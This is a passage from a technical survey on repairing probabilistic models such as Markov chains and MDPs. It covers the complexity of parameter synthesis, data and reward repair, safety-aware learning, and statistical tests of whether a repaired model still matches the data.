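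For large models, parameter lifting can bound the probability over each region without computing f. Whatever the method, the regions must cover the whole parameter space to show that no repair exists. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) report in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever* that lifting settles at least 95% of the parameter space rather quickly, but the only repair may lie in the remaining 5%. If the best achievable probability barely misses the bound, the regions near the best point are also the slowest to settle.

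Lifting also leaves a thin strip uncovered at the edges of the parameter space, because no transition probability may reach zero in a box or on its boundary. Requiring every transition probability to be at least some small positive constant removes the strip, but the proof then covers only the repairs that meet this bound, a slightly smaller set.

### How hard the question is

The existential theory of the reals, or ETR, is the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. It is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and it can be solved with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time. A problem is ETR-complete if it and ETR can each be translated into the other in polynomial time.

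Junges and colleagues classify the computational complexity of deciding whether any parameter values satisfy a bound on the probability of reaching a target. They assume that each unknown probability has the form x or 1 − x.

| Model and bound | Any number of parameters | Fixed number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, ≤ or ≥ | ETR-complete | Polynomial time |
| Markov chain, < or > | NP-hard and in ETR; ETR-hardness open | Polynomial time |
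| MDP, for some policy, ≤ or ≥ | ETR-complete | In NP |
| MDP, for some policy, < or > | NP-hard and in ETR; ETR-hardness open | In NP |
| MDP, for every policy, any of the four | ETR-complete | In NP |

For Markov chains with ≤ or ≥, and for MDPs that must satisfy any of the bounds under every policy, the problem is ETR-complete even if the model has no cycles. Keeping the graph fixed doesn't make these cases easier. Only bounds of exactly 0 or 1 become easy, because the graph then determines the answer. In the last column, "in NP" is an upper bound on the complexity, and the exact complexity for MDPs is unknown.

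The hardness proof turns a polynomial into a Markov chain. Jansen and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether −2x²y + y can be at least 5. A chain can't have negative probabilities, so they rewrite the polynomial as

2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y − 2.

Adding 2 and dividing by 8 gives four terms with coefficients 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. These become the probabilities of four branches, and the remaining 1/8 leads to failure. Within a branch, the run reaches the target only if it passes a test for each factor, so the first branch has tests with probabilities 1 − x, x and y. The chain can reach the target with probability at least 7/8 exactly when the polynomial can be at least 5. This polynomial cannot, because it never exceeds 1 when x and y lie between 0 and 1, but nobody knows a fast way to decide the question when there are hundreds of parameters.

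For MDPs, deciding whether a repair exists is ETR-complete even for strict bounds when the bound must hold for every policy. Each policy can add its own polynomial inequality, and a repair must satisfy all of them at once.

Deciding whether a repair exists within a cost limit is still in ETR, because a limit on a polynomial cost adds just one inequality. Proving that no repair exists is the complementary problem, so it belongs to co-ETR. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) accordingly reports that verifying a region is co-ETR-complete.

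No general repair tool can run in polynomial time on every model unless P = NP. A practical tool therefore needs to be able to return a repair, a proof that none exists, or "undecided". For a Markov chain with a fixed number of parameters, the time to decide whether a repair exists is polynomial in the number of states. The exponent grows with the number of parameters, so this result helps mainly when there are only two or three.

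### Changing the repair problem

When a proof shows that no repair meets the bound, one can measure the shortfall by dropping the cost and optimising f itself. The result is the strictest bound that some repair satisfies or can approach. For the chain of Bartocci and colleagues this is 2/3, and whoever set the limit of 0.3 can decide whether 2/3 is acceptable. For the two conflicting coin requirements, one can maximise the smaller of the two probabilities. A fair coin gives the maximum, 0.25, which is below the required 0.4.

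If the bound must stay, the repair needs more freedom. In the two-toss chain, using separate coins for the first and second toss can lower the target's probability below 2/3. If the first coin lands heads with probability 0.15 and the second with probability 0.85, the target's probability is about 0.26, which satisfies the bound of 0.3.

Only some added parameters make a repair possible. Using a separate coin for the second toss doesn't resolve the conflict between two heads and two tails, because the average of the two coins' probabilities of heads would still have to be both at least 0.632 and at most 0.368. The conflict disappears if the second toss can depend on the first result. For example, if the first toss is fair and the second repeats its result with probability 0.8, two heads and two tails each have probability 0.4. The modeller still has to check that the real system can distinguish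 a first toss of heads from a first toss of tails.

The remaining option is to change the graph. Removing a transition can make an unachievable upper bound achievable. For example, if the coin in the one-coin die must land heads with probability at least 0.9, the probability of a 1 is at least 0.426 as long as tails remains possible, so it cannot meet an upper bound of 1/8. If the coin always lands heads, the procedure never finishes and the probability of a 1 drops to 0. This satisfies the safety property, but the die no longer produces any outcome. A repair that may delete transitions should therefore also be required to satisfy a liveness property, such as eventually producing an outcome.

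Winkler and colleagues show that when a transition's probability falls to zero, the probability of reaching a target can drop suddenly but can't suddenly rise. So if a Markov chain with deleted transitions satisfies a bound of the form "above b", a nearby chain that keeps them all does too. Deleting transitions therefore never makes an infeasible problem with such a bound feasible.

Lower bounds more often require a new transition. Češka and colleagues give an example with states 0 to 4, in which the run must reach state 4 with probability at least 0.1. State 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to state 2 or state 3, depending on the design. A second design choice sets whether the main transition out of states 2 and 3 goes to state 2 or state 4. If it goes to state 2, state 4 is unreachable and no change to the probabilities helps. If it goes to state 4, the run reaches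 that state with probability 1.

The size of each of the four designs is its total number of reachable states and transitions. The smallest design has size 8 but violates the requirement, and the smallest one that satisfies it has size 10. No repair exists if the size limit is 9.

A finite family of designs can be too large to check one by one, so Češka and colleagues use two methods that rule out many designs at once. One combines all designs into a single MDP whose policy may follow a different design in each state, which allows more behaviour than any single design. If even the lowest probability that any policy achieves in this MDP exceeds the property's upper bound, the family contains no repair. Otherwise the method splits the family and repeats the check.

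The other method tests one design and looks for a small part of it that already violates the property. Suppose the probability of reaching state 2 must be at most 0.4. A design that moves from state 0 to state 2 with probability 0.5 violates this in its first step, whatever happens later. The method can therefore discard every design that makes the same choice at state 0.

Češka and colleagues applied this approach to a power manager that switches a device between states such as active and asleep. The requirements limited lost requests and energy use. There were more than 300,000 possible control programs, and their models averaged over 5,000 states. Each of three properties could be satisfied alone, but the researchers proved within 20 minutes that no program satisfied all three. Checking the programs individually took more than 20 hours.

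The counterexample method works best when the requirements are far from achievable, and is considerably slower when the bound is close to the true probability. Češka and colleagues note that finding a suitable design is also NP-complete for a slightly extended kind of family.

These methods choose from a finite list and don't adjust probabilities continuously. To do both, a modeller can solve a separate repair problem for each permitted graph. If every parameter may be 0, 1 or something in between, k parameters give at most 3ᵏ graphs, or 59,049 for ten parameters, so it is best to include only new transitions that an engineer could build.

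## Changing the data or the reward instead: sensor routing and obstacle avoidance

If no permitted change to the transition probabilities makes the model satisfy the property, an engineer can instead change the training data, from which the probabilities were learned, or the reward function, from which the policy is usually derived. Data repair changes the data so that a model relearned from it satisfies the property. Reward repair changes the reward function so that its optimal policy satisfies the property.

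### The order of the repairs

Ghosh and colleagues combined the three kinds of repair into one procedure in 2018:

1. Learn the model from the data without regard to the property. If the reward is unknown, learn it from an expert's demonstrations.
2. Check the property, and stop if it holds.
3. Otherwise repair the transition probabilities or the reward, whichever the engineer wants to change, and check again.
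4. If this fails, repair the data, learn the model again and check it.
5. If this fails too, report that none of these repairs can satisfy the property.

In the version by SRI International, model repair with relaxed limits comes before data repair.

If changing the data doesn't add or remove any transitions, data repair can succeed after model repair fails only if the model repair had too few parameters or too narrow limits. Learning again from the changed data gives the same states with different transition probabilities, and model repair could have produced the same model with enough parameters. After a failure in the third step, it makes sense to ask first whether the real system would allow more parameters.

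### Data repair as a two-level optimisation

Data repair contains one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem chooses a changed dataset D′, and the inner problem is the ordinary learning step:

- Outer: minimise the effort of changing D to D′, subject to the model with parameters Θ* satisfying the property.
- Inner: Θ* minimises L(D′, Θ) + λΩ(Θ), where L is the model's error on the data and Ω is a penalty on complicated models.

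This is a form of machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the learning procedure picks data that will make it produce a desired model. Such problems are usually slow to solve because every candidate dataset requires a new run of the learning procedure. For Markov models, however, the learning step only requires counting and dividing.

Give each trace i in the data a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the analyst keeps the trace and 0 if the analyst drops it. Let nᵢ(s, a, s′) be the number of times that action a in state s leads to s′ in this trace, and let nᵢ(s, a) be the number of times that a occurs in s at all. The estimated probability is then

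P(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(s, a, s′) / Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(s, a).

Both sums are linear in the weights, so every learned probability is a rational function of the weights. On a Markov chain, the probability of satisfying the property is a rational function of the transition probabilities, and so also of the weights. The two levels therefore reduce to a single non-linear program, which model repair tools can solve.

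In the truck log, 100 overtaking steps led to 20 cases of staying behind, 76 of getting clear and 4 collisions. If each collision has weight w, a car that always overtakes collides with probability

f(w) = 4w / (76 + 4w).

The limit of 0.03 requires w to be at most 0.588. The analyst can only delete whole records, so they would have to delete two of the four collisions, which gives a probability of 2/78, or about 0.026.

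A real trace passes through several states, so its weight affects several rows of the transition matrix. If every trace containing a certain transition had zero weight, that transition would disappear from the graph. A small positive lower limit on the weights prevents this.

In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues measured the effort as the number of traces minus Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of trace i. If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the number of dropped traces. But a solver works with fractional weights, and then the choice of formula matters. Their 2016 paper used a variable that is 1 for a dropped trace and minimised the sum of its squares. Dropping one trace counts as 1 under both formulas, but halving the weights of two traces counts as 1.5 under the 2018 formula and 0.5 under the 2016 one. Minimising the 2018 formula therefore tends to drop a few traces completely, while minimising the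 2016 one tends to reduce many weights slightly. SRI International's patent mixes the two conventions: it defines a weight of 0 as a dropped trace but minimises the sum of the squared weights, which is lowest when every trace is dropped.

### A network of nine sensor nodes

Ghosh and colleagues tested model repair and data repair on a wireless sensor network with nodes in a three-by-three grid. The "field" nodes in row 3 are close to where the sensors take measurements, and the "station" nodes in row 1 are close to the base station. A message starts at node n33 in one corner, and the nodes must relay it to n11 in the opposite corner, which sends it to the base station.

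Each node has its own probability of ignoring a message it receives. Otherwise it considers forwarding the message, and the probability of forwarding is the same for all nodes. Each forwarding attempt has a reward of 1, so the requirement R≤X(F n11 has forwarded the message) limits the expected number of attempts to X. Ghosh and colleagues learned the probabilities from message logs and tried three values of X.

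| Limit on expected attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | Holds without repair |
| 40 | Repaired with p = −0.045, q = −0.04 |
| 19 | Reported as infeasible |

The repair adds p to the ignore probabilities of the field and station nodes and q to those of the other nodes. Both values are negative, so every node ignores fewer messages and the network needs fewer attempts. The perturbation is small, with its largest change an eighth of the 0.36 change in the lane-change controller. An engineer can make this repair if the ignore probability is a setting in the nodes' software.

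For the limit of 19, Ghosh and colleagues reweighted the data. They used logs of forwarding attempts, 40% of which succeeded, and logs of how often n11 and n32, a node near the source, ignored messages. They gave each kind of trace its own weight. The weights affect each learned probability only through the ratio k between two of them.

| Learned probability | Formula | Published k | Before | After |
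|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful forward | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6k) | 0.00001 | 0.4 | 0.999985 |
| n11 ignores a message | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5k) | 18.8129 | 0.5 | 0.0505 |
| n32 ignores a message | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5k) | 18.813 | 0.5 | 0.0505 |

In the first row, k is the weight of a failed forward divided by the weight of a successful one. Ghosh and colleagues call the weights probabilities of dropping a trace, but the formula only makes sense if they are weights for keeping it. In a log of 1,000 forwards, the 600 failures together would count as much as 0.006 of a success, so the repair effectively discards them all.

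In the other two rows, k is the weight of an accepted message divided by the weight of an ignored one. A value of 18.8 means keeping about one in 19 ignored messages. If a log contains 500 ignored and 500 accepted messages, the repair keeps about 27 of the ignored ones.

The model learned from the remaining data meets the limit of 19, but its nodes almost never fail to forward a message. The data repair met the limit by changing the forwarding probability, which the two parameters of the model repair did not change. A model repair with a parameter for forwarding could have made the same change explicitly.

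The published weights probably delete more data than the limit requires. Keeping one failed forward in a hundred would still give a success rate of 0.985. Unchanged data correspond to k = 1 in every row, but the results look like those of a solver that minimised the sum of the squared ratios, as in the patent's formula. Such a solver would push the first ratio down to its lower limit, because deleting failed forwards itself reduces the sum, and would raise the other two only as far as necessary.

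### When dropping data is legitimate

The optimiser selects the traces whose removal does most to satisfy the property, without testing whether those traces are wrong. Ghosh and colleagues justify dropping data points because the points could have noisy features or labels. SRI International mentions outliers, data that conflict with a model of the physical world, and malicious injections. An analyst can check for all of these without knowing which property the model has to satisfy.

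The failed forwards in the sensor network don't look like outliers, since they make up 60% of the log. A single fault could still explain them, such as lost acknowledgements that made successful forwards look like failures. In that case, the analyst should relabel the affected records instead of deleting them.

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) describes a more careful method, which starts from a few examples whose labels an expert has verified. The method looks for the smallest change to the training labels that makes the learned model agree with these trusted items, then passes the changed labels to the expert as suspected errors. In one test, a simulated annotator with poor eyesight had mislabelled 133 of 400 images of digits. The method proposed the correct label for more than half of these errors while flagging fewer than 200 images.

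Zhang and colleagues also describe three situations in which the learned model contradicts a trusted item although the training labels are correct. All three have counterparts in Markov models:

- The model is too simple. One state may stand for overtaking on both wet and dry roads, so its collision probability is wrong for each.
- The data don't cover the relevant region. A probability estimated from three visits to a state can be far off even if the log is accurate.
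- The outcome is noisy, and the learning procedure fits the noise.

Deleting data is the wrong remedy for all three. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, a 2022 paper on classifiers, explicitly assumes that harmful training examples, such as those with wrong labels, are the main cause of a model's failures. It leaves other causes, such as a poor local optimum, out of its scope.

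A further difficulty for data repair is that a model can violate a PCTL requirement even when the data are accurate. A trusted item is a known fact, so if the model contradicts it, something must be wrong with the model or the data. A PCTL requirement, however, specifies only how the system should behave. If a car collides too often to meet its safety requirement, an accurate log of that car should produce a model that violates the requirement too. The violation is evidence against the data only if there are independent reasons to believe that the real system meets the requirement.

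It is therefore sensible to use data repair to flag traces that may contain errors. The analyst fixes the weights of verified traces at 1, which the formulation by Ghosh and colleagues permits, and the solver proposes which of the others to delete. Someone then inspects the proposed traces and removes or corrects only those that are wrong regardless of the requirement. If two of the four collisions in the truck log turn out to be false alarms from a faulty sensor, deleting them is right, and would be even if there were no limit on collisions. If all four are genuine, they should stay in the data, even though the model will then still violate the limit.

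### A car that has to pass a van

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate reward repair on a car that has to pass a van and return to the right lane. The model has 11 states. Ten of them are positions on the road:

| Lane | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 | S9 |
| Right | S0 (start) | S1 | S2 (van) | S3 | S4 (target) |

In the last state, S10, the car has left the road or failed to return to the right lane in time. The three actions are driving forward, changing to the left lane and changing to the right lane.

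The reward is unknown at first. Ghosh and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. They assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of three features: φ₁ for the lane, φ₂ for the distance to the nearest unsafe state and φ₃ for whether the state is the target. From one demonstration, the method learns

reward = 0.38φ₁ + 0.29φ₂ + 1.21φ₃.

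(The general formulation limits the length of the weight vector to 1, but this one has a length of about 1.3. Dividing all the weights by the same number would not change the optimal policy.)

The optimal policies for the learned and the repaired reward differ only in S1 and S8. Both drive forward in every state other than S0, S1, S8 and S9.

| State | Expert | Learned reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
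| S0 | Forward | Left | Left |
| S1 | Left | Forward | Left |
| S8 | Right | Forward | Right |
| S9 | Not visited | Right | Right |

With the learned reward, a car in S1 drives forward into the van. One reason may be that S2 doesn't end the run. The car can drive through the van to S3 and reach the target in three moves from S1, whereas driving around the van takes five. Making S2 a state the car can't leave might have removed the problem without changing the reward.

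To repair the reward, Ghosh and colleagues look for the closest weights that satisfy

Q(S1, left) > Q(S1, forward).

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of a car that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. If the later behaviour stays the same, Q is linear in the weights, and so is the constraint. The solution raises the weight of the distance feature from 0.29 to 0.39 and leaves the other two weights unchanged, so the car now turns left in S1.

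This repair changes the reward and leaves the transition probabilities as they were. It also enforces a comparison of two action values instead of a PCTL formula, and the difference matters even in this small example. Under the unrepaired policy, a car that starts in S0 turns left immediately, drives along the left lane to S9 and moves right to the target. If every lane change succeeds, the car never enters S1 and cannot collide. The policy would then satisfy even a limit of zero on the probability of reaching S2 from S0, and would need no repair. The bad action in S1 matters only if the car can get there, for example because a lane change in S0 fails.

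Conversely, satisfying the comparison doesn't guarantee safety. A car can also hit the van by moving right from S7, and the constraint doesn't rule this out, though the repaired policy happens to avoid it. If lane changes can fail, the probability of a collision may exceed a given limit even when the car chooses the better action in every state. A PCTL guarantee requires running a model checker on the Markov chain induced by the repaired policy.

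All the states share three weights, so a change made for S1 affects other states. Here it also changed the action in S8, to the one the expert takes.

A more general version of the problem adjusts the reward of every state and action separately. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, look for a small change to the reward under which every nearly optimal policy avoids forbidden actions. Their definition counts only the states a policy visits, so the bad action in S1 would not count against a policy that never takes the car there. Including nearly optimal policies also adds a margin that protects against ties and small errors, which ">" alone does not.

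Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately lowest-cost change to the reward is NP-hard. There can be exponentially many acceptable policies, and it is hard to know which one can be made optimal at the lowest cost. The same mathematics describes reward poisoning, an attack in which someone alters a reward to force a policy of their choice. Forcing one given policy is easier, and the paper's practical algorithm uses this as a subroutine. The algorithm starts with the best acceptable policy, estimates the cost of making it optimal, and then looks for similar policies with a lower cost.

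### Reweighting trajectories

The general method for reward repair by Ghosh and colleagues is different from the one in their car example. It works with whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. In the learned model, the probability P(U) of a trajectory U is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. The method looks for a new distribution Q that satisfies a rule and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P. (This Q is not the action value above.) For a single rule, the solution is

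Q(U) = P(U) · exp(−λ(1 − φ(U))) / Z,

where φ(U) is 1 if the trajectory obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, λ is the importance of the rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each trajectory that breaks the rule has its weight multiplied by e^(−λ), which is almost zero if λ is large. Ghosh and colleagues state that the other trajectories keep their original probabilities. In fact they have to become more probable, because the total is still 1. The last step estimates a new reward function from Q.

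That step can't always succeed. A reward influences which actions the car chooses, but not what those actions lead to. In the truck model, following and overtaking both carry some risk of a collision. Q can give all collisions a probability close to zero, but no reward function leads to a policy that achieves this. The rules also have to be true or false for a single trajectory, as in propositional, first-order or linear temporal logic. A PCTL bound doesn't qualify, because it concerns the total probability of many trajectories.

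### Learning a reward with a PCTL check

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) brings PCTL into the search for a reward. Its algorithm also learns feature weights from an expert's demonstrations, but it runs a model checker on every policy it finds. If a policy violates the PCTL bound, the checker returns a counterexample, a small set of unsafe paths whose total probability exceeds that bound. The algorithm then chooses new weights that favour the expert's behaviour over earlier policies, and safe policies over the counterexamples. After each failed check, it puts more emphasis on avoiding the counterexamples. It needs a safe policy to start with, and in the worst case it returns that policy.

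In one experiment, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid with some unsafe squares. The expert's own policy enters an unsafe square with probability 24.6%, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations does. The demonstrations must have been selected, since that policy would produce about 2,460 unsafe runs in 10,000. Ordinary learning from these demonstrations produced a policy that enters an unsafe square with probability 82.6%. Zhou and Li explain that the learner had no examples of failure and so didn't recognise the unsafe squares. Data repair could cause the same problem, because it also tends to remove failures. When learning used the model checker to enforce a 20% limit on this probability, it fell to 19.0%.

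A second experiment shows that safety involves a trade-off. A cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans too far while the cart is too far from the centre.

| Policy | Probability of an unsafe state | Average steps upright |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0% | 8 |

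The safest policy lets the pole fall immediately, before the cart has moved far. This policy satisfies every upper bound on the unsafe states but doesn't balance the pole, so a liveness property should accompany the safety property here too.

### Repairing the transitions of a similar manoeuvre

A made-up example shows how the three repairs differ. A car approaching a van has two successive chances to change lane. It succeeds with probability 0.7 at the first and, if that fails, with probability 0.8 at the second. If both attempts fail, it hits the van. The probability of a collision is 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06, which violates the requirement Pr≤0.01(F collision).

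Reward repair can't help, because the car already tries to change lane at every opportunity. No reward function makes its attempts more successful.

Model repair raises the two probabilities by x and y. The problem is to minimise x² + y² subject to

(0.3 − x)(0.2 − y) ≤ 0.01.

At the optimum the constraint holds with equality, and the optimality conditions reduce to x(0.3 − x) = y(0.2 − y). The only solution with non-negative x and y is x ≈ 0.0211 and y ≈ 0.1641, so the new probabilities are about 0.721 and 0.964. Nearly all of the change falls on the second point, because improving the first attempt helps less as the second becomes more reliable. Changing only the second probability, to 0.967, would raise the objective by only 1.4%. As with the lane-change controller, the rounded values violate the constraint, since 0.279 · 0.036 = 0.010044 is slightly above the limit. The values 0.7212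 and 0.9642 satisfy it.

For data repair, suppose that the log contains 200 runs. In 140 of them the car changed lane at the first point, in 48 at the second, and in 12 it hit the van. If each collision has weight w, the learned probability of a collision is

f(w) = 12w / (188 + 12w),

which is at most 0.01 if w is at most 0.158. The trajectory method above would produce the same reweighting with λ = 1.84, since e^(−1.84) is about 0.158. With whole records, the analyst has to delete 11 of the 12 collisions.

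| | Success at first point | Success at second point | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.06 |
| Cheapest model repair | 0.721 | 0.964 | 0.01 |
| Data repair with w = 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.962 | 0.01 |

The two repaired models are almost identical, but they have different uses. An engineer can use the model repair to see how reliable each lane change has to become. The data repair removes most of the collisions from the log, so the resulting model looks safer although the car hasn't changed.

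## Checking what the repaired model says about the real system

A repaired model satisfies its property, but the real system does so only if someone can make it behave like the repaired model and the parts of the model that the repair left unchanged are accurate. A small ε between the original and repaired models doesn't show that either condition holds, because ε measures the difference between two models, not between a model and the real system.

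### Controller or environment

In an MDP, the actions stand for a controller's decisions and the probabilities stand for uncertainty in the environment. Kwiatkowska (2021) lists people, noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware among the sources of that uncertainty. A randomized policy adds probabilities that come from the controller.

An engineer can apply a repair to the controller's probabilities by installing the new policy. The real system then satisfies the property as long as the model describes the environment correctly. A repair to the environment's probabilities, such as the truck repair from 0.04 to 0.024, is only a design target. Engineers still have to build a car that overtakes more safely and confirm with new test drives that it meets the target.

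A log that records actions makes it possible to separate the two kinds of probability. Without such a log, it can help to change only the controller's settings and see which frequencies change.

Algebra can also show whether a controller can produce a repaired row. A policy can only mix the rows of the available actions, so the repaired row must be a weighted average of them. The repaired overtaking row gives "behind", "clear" and "collision" the probabilities 0.2, 0.776 and 0.024. The car stays behind with probability 0.8 if it follows and 0.2 if it tries to overtake, so only a policy that always overtakes gives "behind" a probability of 0.2. But that policy gives "collision" a probability of 0.04 per attempt, not 0.024, so no policy produces the repaired row. With more actions, a small linear program can find suitable weights if they exist.

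Some repairs change both the controller and its environment. In the lane-change controller, the parameter p changes how often the car starts a lane change, which the controller decides. The parameter q changes how often the car abandons one, which may depend on whether other drivers leave a gap. If it does, the engineer should fix q at zero, which raises the value of the repair's cost function by only about 2%.

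A controller may also be unable to tell some states apart. Jansen and colleagues point out that finding a finite-memory policy for such a controller is equivalent to finding suitable parameter values in a parametric Markov chain. The parameters are the controller's action probabilities. Unless its memory differs, these must be the same in states it can't tell apart, so it can't carry out a repair that requires them to differ.

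Even a repair that changes only the controller relies on the environment's probabilities. According to the learned model, a car that is following a truck and overtakes with probability 1/17 at each step has a 3% chance of ever colliding. This figure depends heavily on the estimated collision probability of 0.005 per step while following, which comes from one collision in 200 steps. If the true value is 0.01, and the chance of getting clear is correspondingly lower, a car that always follows collides with probability 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. A car that always overtakes has the same risk, so every policy has a 5% chance of a collision and the repair does not reduce it.

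### Repairing policies learned by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, using rewards as feedback. In *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella look for the highest-value policy whose induced Markov chain satisfies a given PCTL formula. In practice, they learn first and repair afterwards.

Pathak, Metta and colleagues, in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, describe this for a simulated robot arm that defends a goal in air hockey:

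1. The robot learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state.
2. A formula turns these values into a random policy, π(a | s) = e^(κQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(κQ(s, b)). The larger κ is, the more often the robot picks the action with the highest value.
3. Simulated runs of this policy provide the transition probabilities of a Markov chain.
4. A probabilistic model checker computes the chance of reaching an unsafe state.
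5. If the chance is too high, a tool called COMICS finds a set of paths that together violate the current threshold. The repair changes the Q-values along these paths, on the principle that a state is worse the closer it is to an unsafe one.
6. The procedure lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the previous step until the risk is below the required bound.

This avoids unreachable rows, because any set of Q-values defines a policy the robot can execute. The formula also never gives an available action zero probability, so the repair can't delete a transition by ruling out an action.

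The group tested the approach on several robots. In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), the humanoid robot iCub has to reach for objects near obstacles. It learns in a simulator to avoid physical damage, and the paper reports that automated repair was highly effective in bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour. The case studies in *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies* include navigation and manipulation on both real and simulated robots.

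Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015), in *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, propose a scheme for a robot that works beside a person at home. Experts check the robot before it leaves the factory. The user can then calibrate it or change its behaviour, after which it learns again from observing the user. The factory's guarantee doesn't apply to the new policy and surroundings, so the new policy must pass its own check, after a repair if necessary. If the repaired policy also fails, the robot is reset.

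A safer policy may be worse at its task. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge this risk for air hockey but say their experiments show that it need not happen. The truck model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the learned policy overtakes with probability 0.9 at each step, and the repair can change only this probability.

| | Learned policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of overtaking at each step | 0.9 | 0.059 |
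| κ times (Q of overtaking − Q of following) | 2.20 | −2.77 |
| Probability of ever colliding | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| Expected steps until clear or collision | 1.35 | 4.25 |

The risk falls by about 40%, but the car takes three times as long. No faster policy in this model is as safe. In larger models, an equally safe but faster policy may exist, because greedy repair takes rewards into account only heuristically, as Pathak and colleagues note. Computing the expected reward before and after every repair is therefore worthwhile.

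### Repairing actions instead of probabilities

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing learned controllers without using probabilities. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each cell.

The method starts with a set of possible initial states and uses the system's equations of motion to compute where these states can lead. It makes each set slightly too large so that it leaves out no reachable state. If a set touches the unsafe region, ReachECO searches for other actions that would have avoided it. It may have to go back several steps, because a car already going too fast can't avoid an obstacle by braking at the last moment. A constraint solver then searches for one action per cell that resolves all the failures found, favoring actions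 close to the original ones.

In one test, a car with adaptive cruise control must not hit the vehicle in front. Given only a definition of a collision, ReachECO repaired and verified five controllers in about 19 seconds each, changing about 13% of the cells. When it was also given the states that make a collision unavoidable, it changed about 8%. Retraining the same kind of controller with the same information changed 97%. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making the controllers safe didn't worsen their performance on the task in this test.

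A second test involved a car that had been safe in 1,000 simulated runs. The reachability analysis still found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO removed it by changing 39 cells. The 1,000 safe runs show only that the chance of failure is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the violation is a rare event that the simulations missed or a result of the oversized sets.

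Unlike the repair of probabilities, ReachECO changes only actions, so it can't accidentally "repair" the environment. It also gives a different guarantee: if it succeeds, no run of the modelled system enters the unsafe region within the verified time, which was unlimited in the cruise-control test. It can't use a tolerance such as 3%, so if some risk is unavoidable, it returns "unknown". The guarantee still depends on the model. The cruise-control test assumes that the vehicle in front keeps a constant speed, so the proof doesn't cover what happens if that vehicle brakes. So far, the tests cover only systems with few dimensions.

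### Testing a repair against the data

If the repair changes an environment probability, the training data can provide evidence against the claim that the new value describes the real system. Suppose an event occurred in 30 of 100 observations, and the repair raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.45. The standard error of the original estimate is √(0.3 · 0.7/100), or about 0.046, so the repaired value is about 3.3 standard errors above the original estimate.

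The likelihood-ratio statistic compares how probable the data are under the two values:

G = 2 · (30 · ln(0.30/0.45) + 70 · ln(0.70/0.55)) ≈ 9.4.

If the true probability were 0.45, G would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples and 9.4 in about 0.2%. We can therefore reject 0.45 as the system's true probability.

For a whole model, with N(s, a, s′) for the counts, P for the learned probabilities and P′ for the repaired ones, the statistic is

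G = 2 · Σ N(s, a, s′) · ln(P(s, a, s′) / P′(s, a, s′)).

The 5% threshold depends on how many of the tested probabilities can vary independently. It is 3.84 for one, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three. A row with three outcomes has two independent probabilities, since its entries must sum to 1.

For the lane-change controller, G would be about 490 for the initial state alone if the weights of the traces were counts. That would be decisive evidence against the claim that the existing controller already behaves like the repaired model, but not against the repair itself, which proposes a new setting for the controller. After a data repair, the test must use the original log. In a log of 1,000 forwarding attempts, the discarded routing data would give a G of about 12,000.

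Passing the test is weak evidence for a repair. The truck repair, which lowers the collision probability from 0.04 to 0.024, has a G of only 0.92, so it is compatible with the 100 recorded overtaking steps. A collision probability of 0.06 is just as compatible with them, with a G of 0.81, and at that value a car that always overtakes collides 7.5% of the time.

The thresholds above are only rough when an event is rare, and it's better to compute the exact probability of the observed count. With a collision probability of 0.024, the chance of four or more collisions in 100 steps is 22%, so the conclusion is the same. New data are also a fairer test than the training data, because the solver chose the repair starting from the training data.

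Adding the constraint G(v) ≤ 3.84 to the optimisation makes the test part of the repair and limits the repair to values consistent with the data. In the example with 100 observations, these are the values from 0.216 to 0.394. If the property requires 0.45, the optimisation has no solution, which is evidence that the real system violates the property.

If a solution exists, we know only that the data don't rule the property out. A restricted repair makes sense when there are other reasons to believe the property holds, such as separate tests of a component. The repaired model is then an estimate that agrees with both the data and that other evidence. It isn't evidence of safety, because a safety claim has to hold for even the least favourable values the data allow, and the solver picks the most favourable.

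### Guarantees that allow for estimation error

An interval MDP gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single number. The model checker uses the worst combination within these limits. In each row, it first gives every successor its lowest probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until that one reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

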